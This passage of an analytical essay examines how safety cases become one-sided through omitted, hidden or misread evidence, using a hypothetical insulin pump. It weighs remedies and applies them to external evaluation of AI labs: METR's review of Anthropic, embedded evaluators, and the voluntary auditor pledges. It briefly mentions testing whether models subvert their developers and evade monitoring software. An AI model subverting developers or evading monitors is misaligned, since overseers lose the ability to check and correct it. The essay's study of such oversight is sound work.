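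In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report had therefore understated the acceleration by leaving out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

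METR found this by comparing the public document with the private one and doing some arithmetic, without running a new test. A reader with only the public version could not have found it, because "less than two" is true of both 1.97 and 1.2.

The case seems to have become one-sided when Anthropic decided what to tell the public. The staff who wrote the private version had recorded the doubt, so they had neither missed the evidence nor persuaded themselves to discount it. The framing account therefore explains this omission poorly. This doesn't establish strategic advocacy, though, because the company may have wanted to keep the details from competitors, or somebody may have shortened a complicated passage badly.

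METR published a much larger study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. This estimate does not prove that the August report was wrong, because it describes October, includes newer models, and measures how fast the models improved rather than how fast the staff worked. The comparison between the two versions of the August report is stronger evidence.

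METR's study of Anthropic occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about six months of work for one person, compared with four months for the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case. METR interviewed around 15 employees and accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

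According to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic also supplied test scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, figures on computing power, and its own forecasts. The company could refuse individual requests. METR neither tried the unreleased models nor asked to, so it depended on Anthropic's measurements of them.

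Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe where they mattered, but it said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

This is still better than relying on the developer, because METR had seen the evidence and had less to gain from the answer. But outsiders cannot check whether METR read the hidden evidence fairly, and some of that evidence was open to several interpretations. If the decision-maker can see only the reviewer's verdict, the reviewer's biases become harder to correct.

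Anthropic had said in a securities filing earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's reports came out, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. The timing suggests that the review may have had some influence, but the company was already moving toward that conclusion and had months of its own data. By then, the August wording had stood in public for about twelve weeks.

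### Evaluators inside the companies

METR did most of this work under terms that the companies have since begun to change. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

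Six METR staff now have equipment and workspace at Anthropic. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their conclusions. It can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but its power over the November reports was broader, covering any non-public information.

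OpenAI's agreements are more restrictive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give outside researchers employee-level access, but the pilot appeared to fall well short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The terms for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, appear in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in a thread quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

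| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff with employee-like access | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a few models, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Redaction | Company can require it for certain sensitive findings | Company can request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Company can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
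| Publication | No company veto | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | Own editorial control, but no results on models used only inside the company |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, and Transluce must send its report to the company in advance. Delay could matter as much as redaction if the company releases a model in the meantime. METR published its November reports only a week after its work at Anthropic ended, but the August Risk Report was already public by then.

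The difference in access matters most for finding omitted evidence. A reviewer who can look around freely may come across a failed test they didn't know about, but one who has to request each document needs a clue about what to request. Transluce can ask for more than OpenAI has agreed to show it, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so a sceptical reader can draw conclusions from the refusals. This helps, but not with documents Transluce never thought to request.

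OpenAI's rule on conversations could protect an author like D. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator over lunch that the team suspected a problem and decided not to test for it. There may be no record of that decision, and Apollo cannot publish what the engineer said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken or speak loosely, but it most restricts what Apollo can report about the kind of slant that leaves the fewest records.

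Evidence withheld from publication can still reach the people who make the decision. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, including those about internal models. The committee could act on a danger that the public never hears about, but it might not, and the public would have difficulty finding out whether it had.

The OpenAI pilots may go further than METR's autumn work at Anthropic in one respect, because they include new tests. METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far, setting its own priorities and experimenting with versions of the model saved during training. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that models have not tried to do so inside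 OpenAI. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, and claims like these could easily appear in one.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators in general work this way, trying to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. This makes it easy to see which part of the developer's argument a finding affects. But it could also narrow the search, since an evaluator who tests four claims might overlook a danger that concerns none of them. METR's freedom to choose what to look for within the training run partly protects against this.

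Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will instead help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it isn't a check on what OpenAI tells anyone else.

Evaluators who have access may not know how to use it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that their expertise and the use of repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reported. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no agreed standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Until there are, each company can largely decide how closely outsiders can look. Transluce's staff were not due to start until December.

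## Which remedy each diagnosis calls for

A regulator who receives the insulin pump's safety case, which reports seven tests, all passed, can't tell which author wrote it. Suppose the regulator can choose only one remedy. Searching the laboratory's files would expose Author B, who ran all ten tests and hid three failures, but it would turn up nothing on Author A, who never thought of the other three tests. A course on confirmation bias might get A to think of those tests, but B already knows about them. A penalty for lying might deter B, but not Author C, who believes the three failures were spoiled measurements.

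A remedy based on the wrong diagnosis can do harm as well as waste money. If the regulator searches A's files and finds nothing wrong, it will probably trust the safety case more, even though nobody has tested the pump with a failing battery.

### Asking a different question

If the safety claim narrows the author's search for evidence, the easiest remedy is to change the claim. The regulator could ask for an estimate of the risk, as supporters of risk reports want, or for an argument that the system is unsafe. Squair wrote on the System Safety mailing list that he would have more faith in safety cases if they had to undergo "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and more still if authors had to argue that the system was unsafe. He wanted engineers to treat "the system is safe" as a scientific hypothesis and challenge it with independent methods and evidence before anyone accepted it.

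Author A would probably do better under this rule, because explaining how the pump could hurt a patient means imagining how it could fail, and a dying battery is a fairly obvious way. Author B could obey the rule and still hide the failures by arguing at length that the pump is dangerous if dropped in the bath. Author C already knows the three results, so the new question can't reveal them, but it might make C's excuses seem weaker. Business students who listed the weaknesses in their own side of a lawsuit became much less biased, even though they stood to gain from winning.

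Authors can also check whether each piece of evidence bears on the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a measure from the philosophy of science. Write c for the claim and e for the evidence. The weight of the evidence is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

Strong support scores close to 1, evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false scores 0, and evidence against the claim scores below 0. The seven ordinary passes score 0 for the claim that the pump is safe with a failing battery, but A first has to think of making that claim.

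Author C could use the same formula without discovering the error. Suppose an impartial engineer thinks a safe pump would fail the low-battery test 5% of the time and an unsafe one 90% of the time. The failure scores (0.05 − 0.90) / (0.05 + 0.90), or about −0.89, which is strong evidence of danger. But C believes the battery on the test bench was so old that even a safe pump would have failed 85% of the time. C's score is (0.85 − 0.90) / (0.85 + 0.90), or about −0.03, so C leaves the result out, sincerely believing it is weak evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements such as "low" and "high" instead of numbers, which would give C even more leeway.

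### Fixing the tests in advance

An author can also give the regulator a list of tests before running any of them, stating what counts as a pass and when a result may be thrown out.

This would constrain C a good deal. C would have to set an age limit for bench batteries before learning that the pump had failed with one. If that battery turned out to be within the limit, C would have to report the failure. B couldn't quietly drop three tests from a list the regulator already had.

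The list is much less useful for catching author A, who would write down seven tests and run all seven. Author D, who never tests the battery because they suspect it, would leave that test off on purpose. Someone other than the author has to write at least part of the list to catch either of them.

### Leveson and Chambers on required processes

Leveson would go further and have regulators require developers to follow set processes, which she considers immune to confirmation bias. Les Chambers objected that developers can select facts under any regime. He also asked her for a real case in which prescriptive rules had reduced the bias, but she didn't give one.

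Earlier in the thread she had pointed out that SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, had one of the best safety records without using safety cases. But in the same message she called it "dicey at best" to link countries' accident rates to how they regulate safety. Much the same objection applies to a single programme's record.

Whether Leveson's claim is true depends on what the rule requires. Suppose it says, "Run the pump at 5% battery charge and report the dose." A will run the test, D can't avoid it, and C has to report the dose, whatever C thinks of the battery. B would have to falsify a figure, which is riskier than leaving one out. Leveson is right about a rule this specific, and it deals with some of the effects of rewards as well as those of the safety claim.

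If a rule only requires developers to "Carry out a hazard analysis", A still has to think of the battery, and B can carry out a thorough analysis and submit a less thorough one. Chambers replies that prescriptive regulation only ensures that the developer is "going through the motions", and he is right about rules like this. A developer may have run a review and produced "beautiful paperwork" about it, but this often has no bearing on whether the review was good.

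Chambers's railway project had rules of both kinds. The rail authority assigned some hazards to his team and set in advance how much risk it would tolerate, so the team could not overlook those hazards or choose a more lenient standard. But the team also had to identify other hazards itself over the three-year project, and it could have missed some of those.

The two are therefore arguing about different amounts of discretion. Bias can enter wherever the developer has a choice, and a required process removes only the choices the rule-writers thought to specify.

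Leveson also doubted that the United States could find, or would pay for, enough regulators capable of evaluating any argument a company might submit, and she complained that the mailing list was ignoring this point. An inspector can check whether a company ran a listed test much more easily than judge an original argument about why the test was unnecessary. This is a good reason for specific rules whatever causes the slant, provided that the regulator knows which tests to list.

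### Hawkins's method

Hawkins leaves the search to the developer but changes how the developer goes about it. His method has six stages:

1. The developers state a claim and propose a way to support it.
2. They look for challenges to that part of the argument.
3. They decide how to deal with each challenge. They can rebut it, change the system or the argument, give reasons for confidence in a doubtful item, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or plan to monitor the system in use.
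4. They carry out those decisions, then return to the first stage to develop the argument in more detail.
5. People who did not help write the safety case review it, possibly several times during development.
6. Once the system is in use, the developers watch for new evidence and update the case.

According to Hawkins, current practice mostly leaves challenges to a reviewer at the end. In his approach, developers have to challenge their own argument each time they extend it, while they can still change the design. In his pump example, they notice that their list of three hazards may be incomplete and that earlier pumps had caused allergic reactions to their materials, so they add allergic reactions to the list. They also record each challenge and their answer, so a later reader can see which doubts they considered.

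Hawkins designed the method to counter confirmation bias, as well as safety cases written after the design is finished or treated as paperwork. It therefore mainly addresses the cause that the framing account describes. When Author A reached the claim about low blood sugar, they would have to ask what could make it false, and might think of the battery. There is some reason to doubt that this would help, since people told to disprove their guesses did no better at Wason's number puzzle. But Hawkins asks for objections to a particular claim, which is closer to what the business students did when they listed the weaknesses in their case.

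The method would do little to constrain Author B, because the developers choose the challenges, decide which are significant enough to record, and judge their own answers. B could raise and answer four harmless challenges, and the record would make the safety case look more balanced than it was.

Author C could misuse it in good faith. Hawkins's developers consider whether a user might modify the pump, but dismiss the idea because they know of no credible way to do it and their tests show that the pump is tamper-proof. They may well be right, but C could dismiss the three failures at the same stage by writing that no trained user presses the button twice.

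The independent review might catch B or C if the reviewers see the test records. But Hawkins counts people elsewhere in the developer's organisation as independent, and they may want approval too. So far he has applied the method only to his simplified pump, but he plans to try it on more complex systems and have other safety case developers assess it.

### Making omission expensive

If authors knowingly hide results for a reward, the regulator can make hiding them less profitable. Suppose that hiding the three failures gains B's company G dollars, that the fine for doing so is F, and that the chance of discovery is q. The company gains on average from hiding them if

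G > qF.

If a pump maker gains $10 million by leaving failures out of its safety case and has a 5% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $200 million to deter it. A small company might go bankrupt before paying that much. If searching the laboratory's files gives reviewers an 80% chance of finding the failures, a fine of $12.5 million is enough. Access to the files and penalties for omission therefore work much better together.

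Neither would change what Author A does, because A has nothing to hide. The effect on Author C depends on how the regulator words the offence. If the offence is lying to the regulator or knowingly misleading it, C isn't guilty and so has no reason to worry. If the offence is failing to report a test the company ran, C knows that dropping three results would be an offence. C would then report the failures and explain why C thinks they don't matter, and the regulator could judge the explanation. So the regulator should penalise every unreported result, whatever the author thought of it.

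A company that must report every failure has a new reason to avoid tests it might fail, so this rule could turn some Author Bs into Author Ds. The regulator would need to combine the rule with a list of required tests.

It could also change who chooses and pays the assessor, as researchers did in Gujarat, where pollution auditors then filed far fewer false reports. If the developer neither chose nor paid the pump's assessor, the assessor would have little reason to behave like B, but might still resemble A, an honest person who didn't think of the battery.

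### Removing the stake before anyone reads the evidence

Rewards can also bias people who believe they are being fair, and then it matters when the reward ends. In the earlier example, engineers who knew about the bonus while reading put the pump's chance of being safe at 85% instead of 60%. Deliberate exaggeration accounted for 10 of the 25 extra points, and sincere bias for the other 15.

If the regulator cancels the bonus after the engineers have read the file, they no longer have a reason to exaggerate. Their answer falls to 75%, which is what they believe. To get 60%, the regulator would have to cancel the bonus before the engineers opened the file.

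The assessor would therefore need to have no client with an interest in the answer. A promise of impartiality at the end of a project comes too late, as does moving an engineer from the developer's team to the regulator's and asking them to reassess the same pump. Ending payment for approval is not enough either, because agents on a flat fee in the company-valuation experiment were also biased towards their clients.

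A developer can't do this for its own staff, whose jobs depend on the company's success. But it could hide some results from the people who interpret them. For example, an engineer who doesn't know whether the pump passed could decide whether the bench battery was too old for the test to count. That would stop C from finding fault only with the tests that failed.

This wouldn't help with A, who has no failures to explain away. B could evade it by never giving the engineer the records.

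### Telling the reader about the conflict

Disclosure is a much easier remedy to apply. The author or assessor keeps the stake but has to tell the reader about it. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah call disclosure the one striking constant among policies on conflicts of interest.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict generally didn't discount the advice as much as they should have, and that the advisers exaggerated more. Having given a warning, the advisers felt morally entitled to exaggerate. They also had a strategic reason to, since they could expect listeners to discount what they said. The same researchers examined both motives in further experiments for *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

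Disclosing a stake can leave the reader worse off. Suppose an honest assessor would put the chance that the pump is safe at 70%. An assessor with an undisclosed stake says 80%, and the regulator believes it. After disclosing the stake, the assessor says 90% and the regulator takes off 5 points, leaving 85%. The regulator's error has grown from 10 points to 15. Disclosure helps only if it increases the reader's discount by more than it increases the exaggeration.

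Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that not all laboratory experiments have found disclosure harmful, and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and social norms can limit the damage. But they argue that disclosure worked best in experiments that made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. They think disclosed conflicts remain dangerous in medicine, where bias is often unintentional.

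If they are right, disclosing conflicts of interest works better for Author B than for Author C. A regulator who learns of B's bonus and suspects a lie can demand the files. But C is plainly sincere and has a reason for every omission, so the regulator may decide that C's bonus made no difference. A has no conflict to disclose, and a statement saying so could give the regulator unwarranted confidence in the seven tests.

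In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who told clients what jars of coins were worth. The advisers cared about their reputations but had a reason to make one jar seem more valuable. Deck and Tracy conclude that compulsory disclosure can worsen the problem and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. The second conclusion probably doesn't carry over to safety assessors, because their client is usually the developer, while the person they might mislead is the regulator. Competition for developers' business could reward a reputation for leniency.

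Don Moore, who worked on the 2005 study, preferred removing conflicts of interest to merely disclosing them. In *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, he wrote that people find it very hard to work out what a disclosed conflict means for the advice. Regulators don't need a disclosure to know that a developer wants approval. They might learn something from a consultant's or an assessor's disclosure, but they would still have to guess how much to discount what that person says.

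### Answering to people whose views are unknown

Many regimes rely on accountability, meaning that authors expect to have to justify their work to somebody. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large body of research on when this reduces bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve people's judgement.

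Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify something they have already said or done. Tetlock calls this "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience".

These conditions make sense if people prefer to avoid mental effort. When they know what the audience wants to hear, saying it is easiest. When they have already committed themselves, they can put their effort into defending what they said. When they don't know the audience's view and haven't yet committed themselves, they have to anticipate objections, which means looking for weaknesses in their own reasoning.

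Safety case authors often work under nearly the opposite conditions. They know their managers want approval. If they start writing after the design is finished, the company has already committed to a product that the safety case must justify. Making authors more accountable to those managers would probably entrench the bias.

Professionals respond to such pressures too. *Do the Right Thing* reports a study in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes encouraged them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information. A safety engineer who answers to a sales director could easily do the same.

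A regulator could help by appointing a respected reviewer before testing begins and keeping the reviewer's opinions private. This would give Author A a reason to imagine objections, including some about batteries. It would give Author C a reason to do the same before there were any failures to explain away. Author B would also try to anticipate the reviewer's questions, but to hide the failures better.

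### The auditors that six AI companies agreed to hire

Six AI companies are about to choose their own auditors. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met the White House's AI task force to set dates for commitments they had made in September. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. The companies will also adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee at each company meet by then to review compliance.

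The pledges are voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor hired on time could therefore report on a model long after its release. When the companies signed the September accord, Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

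Each company selects its own auditor and will presumably pay it, since the published commitments mention no other source of funding. The commitments also include no protection against dismissal, and a company that can hire an auditor can normally decline to renew the contract. Gujarat's polluters had much the same powers over their auditors before the experiment.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires, or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow assignment and gives a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. If the evaluator had helped design the controls, it would also be assessing its own work.

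An AI company that behaved like Author B could give the auditor a narrow assignment that excludes the failed tests. The auditor could become like Author C, hoping for another contract and sincerely finding the company's explanations convincing. An auditor who mainly understands paperwork and internal controls could resemble Author A, confirming that the company's monitoring software is running without thinking of ways a model might evade it. Desai sees a need for both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and says that neither kind of expertise automatically qualifies someone to assess everything.

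Desai recommends minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent checks on the auditors' work. The checks are the most promising, since they resemble the repeat readings in Gujarat. Disclosure is the least promising, given what Cain and colleagues found. Desai herself discloses that her firm, Schellman, sells the kind of accredited assurance she is writing about. Readers can check her criticism of the accord against its text, but they have no good way to tell how much her firm's interests influenced her enthusiasm for accreditation.

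To follow Gujarat more closely, the six companies would pay into a common fund and an outside body would assign the auditors. Each auditor would have a fixed term and a right to see the test records, and a company would have to give public reasons for dismissing one. The outside body would assign auditors before they had read any evidence, so that none would study the records while hoping to please a company that had chosen it.

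Random assignment would be difficult because few firms can evaluate the most capable AI models, far fewer than can measure smoke from a chimney. Companies would also worry about giving trade secrets to an auditor they hadn't chosen. Even without random assignment, the companies could adopt the fixed term and the protection against dismissal before the end of December. They could also let the board committee, rather than the managers responsible for releasing models, appoint and dismiss the auditor. The directors would still have some stake in the auditor's conclusions, because a company's shareholders usually gain from a release.

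None of these terms would help an auditor think of a danger the company had missed. For that, the contract would have to give the auditor the time, expertise and authority to run new tests. Evaluators already working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have some of these, on terms the companies set.

### Choosing without a diagnosis

The regulator usually won't know which kind of author wrote a safety case, and nobody knows how common each kind is. Suppose that of every 100 one-sided safety cases, 60 came from authors like A, 10 from authors like B and 30 from authors like C. A search of the files would find omitted failures in 40 cases and nothing wrong with the other 60. If the numbers for A and B were swapped, the same search would find omitted failures in 90.

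It makes sense, then, to begin with remedies that don't depend on the diagnosis. For a known hazard such as a failing battery, the regulator can require a test, have someone outside the company run it, and publish the result. That deals with all four authors. For hazards that aren't yet on anyone's list, no single remedy does as much, so the regulator has to combine several.

| Cause of the slant | Remedy | What the remedy leaves untouched |
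|---|---|---|
| The safety claim narrows an honest author's search (Author A) | Ask for a risk estimate or an argument that the system is unsafe; challenge each claim while the design can still change; let someone else set some of the tests | Results that an author hides; hazards that nobody thinks of |
| A reward leads the author to hide results (Author B) | Open the test records; penalise every unreported result; let someone else choose and pay the assessor | Tests that nobody ran |
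| A reward leads the author to avoid a revealing test (Author D) | Require specific tests and have an outsider run them | Hazards that the rule-writers don't know about |
| A reward biases a sincere author's reading of the results (Author C) | Remove the stake before anyone reads the evidence; fix the grounds for discarding a result in advance | Tests that nobody ran; results that someone withholds from the reader |
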